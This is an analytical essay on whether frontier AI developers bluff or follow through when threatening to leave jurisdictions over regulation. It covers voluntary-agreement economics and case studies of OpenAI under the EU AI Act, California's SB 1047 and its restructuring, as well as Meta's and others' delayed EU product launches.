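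That assumes the firm keeps its word. Fleckinger and Glachant acknowledge that an agreement makes sense in fewer cases when enforcement is poor. This is a serious problem for AI, because a developer can usually drop a voluntary commitment.

They also found that a firm can weaken the threat of a law by acting before negotiations begin, because the regulator then has less to gain from a law and makes less effort to pass one. Suppose a developer voluntarily spends $20 million on safety, which lowers the chance of the law from 30% to 20%. The highest total cost it would accept, including the $20 million, falls from $114 million to $92 million. In their main model, such early steps leave society worse off when an agreement follows, but better off when the government can only legislate. Publishing a safety framework before anyone proposes a law could have either effect.

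The evidence from pollution mostly supports the idea that threatening regulation works. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their toxic releases more where membership was higher. This measure is indirect, since places with many conservationists may also have customers and neighbours who press firms to pollute less.

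*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) used a more precise measure. In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) signalled that it would enforce a long-neglected rule on old power plants, and it later sued the owners of 46 of them. The researchers estimated each plant's risk of a lawsuit from its earlier emissions and investments. Just before the lawsuits, emissions had fallen by about 10% at plants whose risk was one standard deviation higher. Owners had good reason to cut emissions, because current emissions also affected whether the EPA sued. But the EPA was threatening to enforce an existing law, and the owners couldn't move their plants abroad.

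The most relevant test involves metal finishers, which plate and coat metal parts. They faced a proposed water pollution rule, which the EPA made stricter in 2001, and could join a voluntary programme with targets and free technical help. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied the air emissions of 199 facilities, 65 of them members. Over the whole period, membership brought little or no extra reduction, although members did better than non-members in the later years. The threat of regulation was associated with large reductions in both groups, which also reacted strongly when the proposal became stricter.

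The EPA then exempted the industry from the final rule, because its analysis showed that half of the independent finishing shops would close. The participation condition would have failed for those shops. But many metal finishers are small firms with one site, so the rule would have taken a large share of their earnings. A frontier developer with billions in sales could afford a much larger bill.

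Laboratory experiments suggest the same. Suter and Segerson found in *Voluntary-threat Approaches To Reduce Ambient Water Pollution* that the results depended heavily on how severe the threatened tax was and whether participants could talk to each other.

These studies mostly measured pollution. They are good evidence that threats make firms do more, but weak evidence that firms stay candid. A developer under threat might adopt every measure that an official could check and become less open about what its engineers suspected but hadn't yet tested.

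### Rules that bind rivals too

When several firms are involved, each may hope that the others will do enough to prevent a law. In a 1997 working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli found that this free-riding can make an agreement less likely. But in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) modelled an industry that had to meet a joint target or pay a tax, and found that some firms would still have reason to take part while others did nothing.

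*A Bargaining Model of Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Manzini, 2000) found that in negotiations with all firms together, the firm most hostile to controls essentially determines the outcome. If the same is true of AI, asking only for what all developers will accept would let the least willing one set the terms.

A symmetric rule binds a developer's rivals as much as the developer itself, which can make it much cheaper to obey. In the invented example, suppose four-fifths of the cost of delay is business lost to rivals. If the rivals have to wait too, that loss disappears. The rule on sale then costs the developer $180 million instead of $380 million. The rule on training costs $580 million instead of about $2.4 billion, so obeying it costs less than the $1.5 billion the developer would lose by leaving. This may be one reason developers sometimes call for common rules.

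However, a developer that left could release new models in the rest of the world while its rivals were still waiting for permission. If that earned it more than $920 million a year in extra profit, leaving would pay. Binding every developer that stays therefore removes one reason to leave but creates another, unless the rule also applies to those that leave. A rival that never sold in the market would have the same advantage.

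A symmetric rule on training works best if it covers both the places where firms train and the places where they sell. If it covers only one large market, its effect depends on how many serious competitors need that market.

### Threats that work without a departure

The calculations so far address whether a firm would leave. Many political scientists would object that a firm often gets what it wants without leaving, because a government that fears losing the firm gives in first.

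Hirschman distinguished between two responses to discontent, exit (taking one's business elsewhere) and voice (staying and complaining in the hope of improving things). He thought owners of capital could threaten exit to block reforms or make them more costly. But he thought this threat was much weaker in the largest and most powerful countries, where owners feel they have nowhere else to go and try to influence opinion and policy instead. His view suggests that frontier developers would lobby hard in Washington and mostly reserve threats to leave for other countries.

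The political scientist Charles Lindblom went further in 1977, arguing that business has a "privileged position" in politics. Governments depend on firms for jobs and growth, so they give firms' wishes a kind of attention that other interest groups don't get. Blokland, in *Politics is no Match for Business*, illustrates this with Tesla's car factory in Brandenburg, a German state of about 2.5 million people. The factory was expected to bring 12,000 jobs initially, other states wanted it, and ministers courted Elon Musk enthusiastically.

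Yet Tesla had to go through Germany's permit procedures. It had planned to start production in July 2021 but didn't open the factory until March 2022. Musk complained about the rules, but by then Tesla had spent billions there, and it stayed. The case supports Lindblom's claim that large investors get a lot of attention, but Tesla didn't get everything it wanted.

In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) work out when a threat to leave should succeed. In their model, a government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, complain or accept the loss. The government gives it back only if she would otherwise leave and it values keeping her more than what it took.

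In the invented example, the developer could credibly threaten to leave over the rule on training, but not over the $380 million rule, because it would lose $1.5 billion by carrying out that threat. Even when a threat is credible, the government should give in only if it values the developer's presence and cooperation more than the rule. A government that feared a catastrophe might let the developer leave.

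Some technology firms have influence that doesn't depend on leaving. Culpepper and Thelen (2018), in *It’s Hard to Unplug from the Matrix*, call it "platform power" and trace it to the many consumers who rely on a firm for goods, services or information. Politicians hesitate to upset those consumers. A threat to leave can also use this reliance. Uber told Californians that it might pull out of the state in order to persuade them to vote for Proposition 22, according to the political science site Good Authority. The measure would deny Uber's drivers the rights of employees. Voters passed it in November 2020, though they may have had other reasons. A developer whose chatbot millions of people use at work could make a similar appeal.

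### How to read the record

Governments rarely know a firm's true costs, so they have to judge its threats without that information. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Suppose one developer would leave over a two-month delay and another would accept a delay of up to 11 months. Both gain if legislators believe they would leave over two months, so both have reason to threaten it. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the possibility of leaving the EU in 2023, legislators could not tell from his words alone which kind of firm OpenAI was.

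Actions are better evidence than statements that a developer is willing to leave. A firm that stops signing up new customers or gives notice on its data centre contracts loses money, and a bluffing firm has less reason to accept the loss. Technology firms sometimes carry out threats to withdraw, as Meta did when it blocked news in Canada. Even an unfulfilled threat can lose a developer some business, because a bank may hesitate to build its systems on a model whose maker says it might leave.

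There are also few cases, because only a handful of firms train frontier models and only a handful of governments have made serious demands of them. If ten developers facing strict rules each had an independent one-in-four chance of leaving, all ten would still stay about 6% of the time. Real cases are less informative than that, because the same firms appear repeatedly and watch what the others do.

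A deeper problem is the selection effect that arises when governments soften demands before firms have to meet them. Suppose every developer would leave over a rule that cost it more than $1.5 billion, and legislators, knowing this, cut the cost of every proposal to below $1 billion. No developer would leave, and an observer might conclude that developers don't leave over strict rules, even though the fear of their leaving had shaped every law. The metal finishers are a real example, since a list of closures caused by the final rule would omit the shops that the EPA exempted to keep them open.

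Clark and colleagues find the same bias in their model. If a government depends on a citizen who could credibly leave, it takes nothing from her, so there is no dispute to observe. The most powerful actors are therefore the least likely to complain. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, the two sides always reach an agreement, so the threatened law never comes into force and nobody sees how the firm would have responded.

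The history of a demand can show whether legislators weakened it after a firm threatened to leave, though they may have done so for other reasons, such as cost. The most informative cases are those where a government kept a costly demand despite a firm's objections. If the firm then stayed and complied, it was probably bluffing or had misjudged its own costs.

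## Threats to leave the European Union and California

Between 2023 and 2025, three disputes raised the possibility that OpenAI or similar firms would leave a jurisdiction over its government's demands. The disputes were over the EU's AI Act, California's safety bill SB 1047, and a review by state attorneys general of OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. OpenAI left neither the EU nor California. But the strictest version of each demand never took effect, so OpenAI may have been bluffing, or governments may have given way before it had to choose. The order of events helps distinguish these explanations.

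### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that helps decide whom to hire. By 2022 European lawmakers were debating whether general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, should count as high-risk by default. This classification would have brought strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Lawmakers also considered requiring developers to disclose whether they had trained models on copyrighted material, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations* (2023).

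After a panel at University College London on 24 May 2023, Altman said that OpenAI was "gonna try to comply" with the law (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating", he said, adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". He called the law "not inherently flawed" and objected mainly to its high-risk category.

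Taken literally, Altman's statement was weaker than the headlines suggested. He said OpenAI would leave if it was unable to comply, and any firm in that position has to leave or break the law. He didn't say it would leave if complying was possible but expensive. But a developer that finds a rule too costly has an incentive to call compliance impossible. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that Altman told Reuters the draft "would be overregulating" but that he had heard it would be pulled back. He suggested changing the definition of a general-purpose AI system.

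Eight days earlier, Altman had asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful models and could take licences away. Licensing is stricter than anything he was objecting to in Europe, so strictness alone doesn't explain his objection. Supporting licensing carried little risk for OpenAI because Congress had not drafted a law, while the EU was close to a vote on its rules.

European politicians answered sharply. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the EU's internal market, told Reuters that the rules "cannot be bargained". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, refused to let American companies blackmail lawmakers. If OpenAI couldn't meet basic safety and transparency requirements, she said, "their systems aren't fit for the European market", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says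 Sam Altman* (2023). On her view, the law would be working as intended if a developer left because its models couldn't meet the requirements. Her German colleague Sergey Lagodinsky said individual provisions might change but the general direction wouldn't.

On 26 May, two days after his remark, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course [had] no plans to leave". The EU had made no concessions in between. ITPro attributed the reversal to the backlash. The Decoder said OpenAI had never planned to hand Google a market of more than 500 million customers.

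OpenAI's other behaviour that spring supports the commercial explanation. Altman was using the same tour to look for a European site for a research and engineering office, according to Tech Wire Asia's *OpenAI can't leave, won't leave Europe*. ChatGPT had also recently been offline in Italy because of a dispute with the country's data protection authority, and OpenAI made concessions, changing its product to get back into the market. Those concessions were probably cheaper than complying with high-risk rules would have been, so the Italian case doesn't show that OpenAI would have accepted any terms.

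OpenAI's lobbying had begun nearly a year before the threat. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, described documents that Time magazine had obtained through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and worried aloud that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. In September the company sent a seven-page paper arguing that GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT, was not high-risk "by itself", although people could use it in high-risk ways. It made several specific requests:

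- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work.
- Some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions, should not count as high-risk.
- Developers should be able to update a model quickly for safety reasons without first going through a long official assessment.

The text the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 gave OpenAI much of this. It didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it gave providers of "foundation models" (powerful models trained on large quantities of data) a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments and disclosures about copyrighted training material. Parliament also left out the amendment about authentic-looking content. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital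 Rights told Perrigo.

The exit threat probably contributed little to this result. DW reported that lawmakers had reached common ground on a draft earlier in May, before Altman spoke. The vote came only three weeks after his remark, which he had retracted within two days. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models. In Hirschman's terms, OpenAI seems to have gained much more from voice than from exit.

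In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy also pushed for softer rules, backing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for generative AI, according to Reuters' *Sam Altman's ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight* (2023). France and Germany had their own AI developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, so both governments had a reason to want lighter rules regardless of what OpenAI did.

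The final Act, adopted in 2024, was stricter than self-regulation. Its separate chapter on general-purpose models requires providers to document their models, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity.

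Whether this counts as softening depends on the starting point. The final duties are lighter than those of the high-risk category that OpenAI feared, but the Commission's original 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for general-purpose models. Over three years of negotiation and lobbying, the law's demands on a company like OpenAI grew, though by less than some lawmakers had wanted.

OpenAI expanded in Europe while the EU was finishing the law. It announced an office in Dublin in September 2023 and later opened others, including in Paris and Munich. It also signed the Code of Practice. This is good evidence that binding duties to test models and reduce risks won't drive OpenAI out of a market as large as the EU. It is weaker evidence about how OpenAI would have responded to the high-risk label, which it never had to accept.

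### California's SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill that would have required much more than annual safety reports, though Soares summed it up that way. The version that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models that a firm made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and cost more than $10 million. These thresholds would have exempted most start-ups.

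Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. The developer would also have had to write and follow a safety protocol that explained how it would test for "critical harms", and publish a redacted copy. These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere didn't count.

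The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have needed an independent audit every year from 2026, and would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general, who could have sued them. The bill combined disclosure, required testing and outside audit, the first three steps on the ladder of strictness, but didn't require permission to train or release a model. Developers would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general could then have challenged their judgement in court.

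SB 1047 would not have made developers wait for a licence, so they would have lost little to delay unless their own tests found a danger or the state went to court. Delay was the largest cost of complying in the earlier hypothetical example. SB 1047 should therefore have been much less likely to drive firms out than a rule requiring permission to train.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener, on 21 August 2024, warning that it would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, also quoted a warning from Representative Zoe Lofgren that companies might "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California". Kwon predicted that other people would leave, but he did not write that OpenAI itself would.

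According to Fortune (2024), Wiener called the claim that firms would leave California a "tired argument" because the bill would have applied to firms doing business in the state, wherever they were based. Of the responses in Kwon's letter, only keeping models out of California could therefore have let a firm avoid the bill.

Wiener also complained that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). His complaint is slightly unfair, because Kwon did object to giving state agencies responsibility for national security risks such as biological weapons. But Kwon's main argument was that the federal government should regulate frontier models instead. He didn't argue that OpenAI couldn't afford the safety protocols or the audits.

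By the time Kwon wrote, legislators had weakened the bill. Anthropic had offered to support it if they amended it, and in mid-August they adopted many of the company's suggestions. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) placed the new version about "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". Its chief executive, Amodei, now thought the benefits "likely" outweighed the costs, though he wasn't certain.

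Anthropic's letter is the best evidence of how much the bill would have burdened a developer. Amodei wrote that the amended bill presented "a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours". Legislators had rejected several of Anthropic's requests, such as changes to the deadlines for reporting incidents, so the company had no obvious reason to understate the burden. However, Anthropic already had a safety framework similar to the one the bill required, and a firm that had to build one from nothing would have faced a greater burden.

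Amodei also partly supported the case for modest demands. He argued that the bill drew so much opposition partly because its supporters paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late. If so, they could have avoided some resistance by removing requirements that did little for safety. That approach is closer to Karnofsky's advice about risk reduction per unit of pain than to asking only for what firms will accept.

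Other developers disagreed about the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and Meta argued that it would make California an unfavourable place to develop and deploy AI, ThePrint reported. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would also have been covered, wrote on X in late August that California should probably pass it. These developers faced the same proposed rule, so its strictness alone does not easily explain why they reacted so differently.

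In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that Wiener and the Assembly had "amended substantially" but still saw substantial problems with the bill. Some members of Congress had already urged Newsom to veto it. Warnings about departures may have worried some state legislators, but not enough of them to stop the bill. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49 to 15, and the Senate then passed the bill by 29 to 9.

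OpenAI's cooperation with federal testers grew during the same dispute. On 29 August, the day of the Senate vote, the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's earlier name) announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that would give it access to major new models before and after release. Eight days after opposing a fairly strict state bill, OpenAI was offering a federal body more access than the law required. This counts against the strong version of the withdrawal argument and fits the models of voluntary agreements better, since a firm facing a possible state law has good reason to show that voluntary federal testing is adequate. However, the institute wasn't the body making the demand, and California had no testing programme for OpenAI to withdraw from.

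Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message (Newsom, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on more evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

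Newsom never mentioned firms leaving. He also rejected the central argument of OpenAI's letter by writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress didn't act. If he had mainly feared that developers would leave, he probably wouldn't have written this or complained that the bill ignored smaller models, since covering them would have burdened more companies.

Newsom's veto message is a public justification, however, and a governor who gave in to a threat would have little reason to say so. He opened by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he warned against "unnecessarily thwarting the promise of this technology". He clearly cared about the industry's future in the state and may have feared that companies would leave. The message doesn't show how much that possibility influenced him compared with the opposition from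 developers and prominent members of his own party.

### OpenAI's restructuring

The third dispute began with charity law. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had authority to review the change and could sue to stop it or set conditions for allowing it.

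In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the company's restructuring. The Journal described the idea as a "last ditch effort", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). OpenAI replied that it was proud to be a California company and had "no plans to leave". Even if accurate, the report described only private discussions. But California officials could read it, so it could work as a threat even if OpenAI never intended one.

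The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI needed the new structure for a $19 billion funding deal. A refusal could therefore have cost it far more than a typical compliance programme, which makes it more plausible that executives seriously considered leaving.

It is much less clear that leaving California would have helped OpenAI. California's attorney general supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in the state. Moving the headquarters to Texas, for example, wouldn't have ended that authority while OpenAI kept charitable assets or customers in California. Delaware would also have kept its authority over a Delaware nonprofit. Trying to move charitable assets during an investigation might well have provoked the lawsuit that OpenAI wanted to avoid.

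OpenAI had made its largest concession before the report appeared. In May 2025, after pressure from both attorneys general, it agreed that the nonprofit would keep control of the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the original plan and the revised one. The final terms followed in October. In Delaware's settlement, the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, agreed not to object on several conditions:

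- The nonprofit alone appoints the directors of the new company and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can order safeguards, including a halt to a model's release.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the same information as its directors.

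The California Attorney General obtained similar terms in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). OpenAI also agreed to keep its headquarters in the state, publish annual reports on progress towards its mission, and make senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

The committee's power to halt releases is less strict than a government power to block them, because the committee belongs to OpenAI's own nonprofit and the state can't order it to act. The committee also had this power already. California's main additions were a contract to preserve the committee's role and a duty to give notice of any material change to its authority. The restructuring deal therefore made it harder for OpenAI to abandon an existing safeguard quietly, but it gave the state no power to judge whether a model was safe.

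The promise to stay is also weak, because it is subject to the directors' legal duties and their ability to advance the mission, and OpenAI only has to give 21 days' notice before moving a headquarters out of California. Even so, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, presented it as a gain, telling Fortune (2025) that the state had secured "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California", alongside concessions on safety and charitable assets. Altman had personally assured him that the company would stay and expand, and the Wall Street Journal reported that such assurances helped win approval, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI's Pledge To Stay In California Helped Clear Path*.

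OpenAI may therefore have benefited from the possibility of leaving, because a promise to stay is worth more to a state after reports of plans to leave. Critics thought the deal was too lenient, and CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that they called it "full of holes". In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit it, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). But there is no public record of the terms Bonta would have demanded if nobody had mentioned leaving.

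The two states also got concessions from a reluctant OpenAI because they could withhold something it wanted. The company gave up its original plan, accepted binding terms and agreed to regular meetings with California officials. These terms were mostly about corporate governance, so they are only indirect evidence of how the company would respond to a strict testing law.

### Whether the threats were empty or worked

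| Threat or warning | What OpenAI did | What happened to the demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2023: OpenAI would leave if it couldn't comply | Retracted the threat in two days, then expanded in Europe | Lawmakers dropped the high-risk default but adopted separate binding duties |
| SB 1047, 2024: engineers, entrepreneurs and companies might leave | Stayed in California and lobbied for federal rules | Legislators weakened and passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it |
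| Restructuring, 2025: executives reportedly discussed leaving | Denied any plan to leave and promised to stay | The attorneys general accepted a revised plan with conditions |

OpenAI's threat to leave the European Union looks empty in the sense that the company dropped it before getting anything in return. There is also little evidence that it worked, since OpenAI's detailed lobbying and the agreement on a draft both came before the threat.

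SB 1047 is harder to judge. Legislators made the main August amendments before OpenAI sent its letter, and many of them followed requests from Anthropic, which was offering its support. But Lofgren had already warned about companies leaving, and the veto removed the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. SB 53, which California passed a year later, concentrated on transparency and drew on advice from experts Newsom had convened. The selection effect would produce this sequence, but Newsom could also have preferred a milder law for the reasons he gave. Fear of departures may have contributed to the veto, but the available evidence doesn't show that it was decisive.

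The restructuring is the best candidate for a threat that worked, because Bonta said publicly that he valued the promise to stay. It also had the least to do with how strict a safety rule was.

None of the three disputes shows that a developer would leave over moderately stricter safety rules, and the European one is fairly good evidence that OpenAI wouldn't. The disputes can't show what other firms would do, because OpenAI had a large consumer business in Europe and most of its leadership in San Francisco. It had more to lose by leaving than a developer with few European customers or a headquarters elsewhere.

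## Products held back from a market

Developers have seldom left a jurisdiction over a rule, but they have often kept a single product out of one, which costs them less.

### Llama and the EU

Meta was the company that most openly held back a product. Its Llama models were open-weight, meaning outside developers could download and build on them. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its next multimodal Llama model in the EU. The model could work with images, audio and video as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quoted the company blaming "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

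The dispute was about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, not the AI Act. In May 2024 Meta announced that it would train its models on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. It sent Europeans 2 billion notifications and emails linking to an opt-out form, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. Regulators ordered a pause in June and sent Meta dozens of questions a couple of weeks later. Meta complained that it had briefed them months earlier and received little feedback, and that Google and OpenAI were already training on European data.

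Strict rules don't explain this well, because Britain has a nearly identical data protection law and Meta planned to release the model there. The British regulator had also asked Meta to pause its training plans. Meta then made its opt-out slightly easier to use and launched its AI assistant without an explicit objection from the regulator, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta AI is finally coming to the EU but with limitations*. The rules were about equally strict, but Meta could find out much sooner in Britain than in the EU what regulators would tolerate.

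Meta put the decision into effect through the licence terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to its multimodal models from anyone "domiciled in" the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. Every Llama 4 model can handle images, so the clause covers the whole family. It exempts people who only use a product built on the models. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* adds that a company based elsewhere may sell such products in the EU and have staff in its EU offices work on them. An American company could therefore sell EU customers a Llama 4 product that a start-up in Paris would not be allowed to build.

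This arrangement mostly hurt European businesses and did little to keep Europeans away from the models. Those businesses were well placed to complain to their own governments, whether or not Meta intended that. The GDPR didn't clearly require Meta to withhold anything. The company released a large text-only Llama model in the EU that same summer. Maginative's *Meta's AI Assistant Expands to 41 European Countries with Limited Capabilities* reports that when Meta later brought its assistant to the EU, it said the underlying model "wasn't trained on first-party data from users in the EU". Meta could presumably have trained a multimodal model the same way.

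Meta had similarly withdrawn generative models in Brazil after the data protection authority there struck down part of its privacy policy, according to *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*.

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, reached 41 European countries in March 2025, about 18 months after its American launch. Meta blamed the delay on Europe's "complex regulatory system" in *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025). The European version couldn't create images or answer questions about them because Meta still wasn't offering its multimodal models there (The Decoder, *Meta launches AI assistant in EU with limited features*). In April, Meta announced that it would resume training on Europeans' public posts (Fortune, 2025). By then, European data protection authorities had published a joint opinion with more guidance for developers on when such training was lawful.

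Meta's newest models no longer follow the Llama pattern. According to Fortune (2026), Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, mainly for its own products. When it opened the model to outside developers in July, it admitted only those in the United States (de Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026, *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API*). That launch also excluded Canada and Japan, so European law can't be the whole explanation. Meta later extended access to more countries.

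In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model with open weights. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which grants worldwide rights with no exception for Europe. The release came eight days after the EU AI Office gained its enforcement powers. If fear of safety rules had kept multimodal Llama out of Europe, Meta would probably have become more cautious then. But a model this small may fall below the threshold for the AI Act's heaviest duties, so the comparison is imperfect.

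Meta's personal agent, also called Muse, can browse the web, send emails and book appointments for its user. It launched in the United States on 8 September 2026 and in the EU on 7 December. Vegvari (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*, names no law as the cause of the delay, but notes that Meta told the European Commission about the launch in advance. Britain got the agent in November, after Meta revised its terms of use in talks with the competition regulator and made a voluntary monitoring commitment to the data regulator, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). In Britain at least, Meta was cooperating with officials during the delay. Meta had refused to sign the Code of Practice, but it still launched the agent in the EU, where the AI Act applied.

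### Late launches by other developers

Other developers have also released products late in the EU. The table compares each product's US and EU launches. Apple doesn't train frontier models, but its case shows the effect of competition law most clearly.

| Product | American launch | Delay in the EU | Law blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | Nearly 4 months | Data protection |
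| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | 10 months | No specific law |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | About 18 months | Data protection |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | May 2024 | 10 months | No specific law |
| OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | September 2024 | 4 weeks | No specific law |
| Multimodal Llama models | September 2024 | Never released to EU developers | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | 5 months | Competition |
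| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | Nearly 3 months | No specific law |
| Meta's Muse agent | September 2026 | 3 months | No specific law |

Developers blamed three of the nine delays on data protection law, one on competition law, and none on a safety rule. For the other five, they named no specific law, so safety rules could have contributed. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and eight of the nine products had launched in the United States before then. The table is therefore only weak evidence that safety law doesn't delay products, though it is good evidence that data protection law does.

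The details of a delay sometimes help rule out a law as the cause. Sora was missing from Britain as well as the EU, and Britain has a version of the GDPR but neither the AI Act nor the EU's competition rules for large platforms. The AI Act's ban on software that infers people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools, and it took effect in February 2025, more than three months after Europeans had received OpenAI's voice mode. Some users had suspected that this ban was why the voice mode was late.

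Google postponed Bard's EU launch in June 2023 after the Irish data protection regulator said it hadn't received a proper assessment of the privacy risks. Google gave users more information and more control over their data, and launched Bard there in July. Because of the delay, the regulator got the assessment and the changes before millions of Europeans had started using the product.

Apple blamed the delay of Apple Intelligence on European iPhones on the Digital Markets Act, which makes the largest platforms open some of their features to competitors. The law covered the iPhone's operating system but not the Mac's, and Europeans could use Apple Intelligence on a Mac months before they could use it on an iPhone. This is unusually good evidence that the law caused the delay, since the company, the customers and most of the features were the same. But it doesn't show that Apple couldn't have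 complied sooner. Apple was campaigning against the law, and called for its repeal in 2025, so it could benefit from customers' annoyance about missing features.

Copyright law mattered most in France. AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above its search results, reached several EU countries in March 2025 but not France. The French press linked the omission to Google's long dispute with publishers over payment for news.

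### When a government closes the market

Sometimes a government shuts a product out, and the developer has to decide what it will pay to return. (Washington's restrictions on new models, after which Anthropic took models offline in June 2026, raise different questions, because they came from the developer's home government.)

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, didn't tell people about it, and didn't check users' ages. ChatGPT had also exposed some users' payment details and conversation titles on 20 March. OpenAI couldn't run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked access there.

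In April the authority listed what OpenAI had to do before it would lift the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block began, having made several changes:

- It explained on its website what personal data it used for training.
- It gave people in Europe a form for objecting to that use, including people who had never used ChatGPT.
- It let people ask for the deletion of false information about them.
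- It asked Italian users to confirm that they were adults, or were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

None of these changes required OpenAI to retrain a model or delay a new one, so they were a small burden compared with losing access to a country of nearly 60 million people. They also answered complaints that any other EU regulator could have made under the same law, so leaving Italy would have spared OpenAI very little. It would have faced the same questions in France and Germany.

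Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, which implies revenue of less than €1 million. Considering Italy alone, leaving would have been more profitable than staying. OpenAI stayed and appealed, and it had already changed its product by the time a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

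By contrast, when the same Italian authority questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority then ordered a block. But DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea, where it suspended downloads in February and resumed them in April after changing how it handled personal data. So a developer's willingness to comply can vary by country even when the demands are similar.

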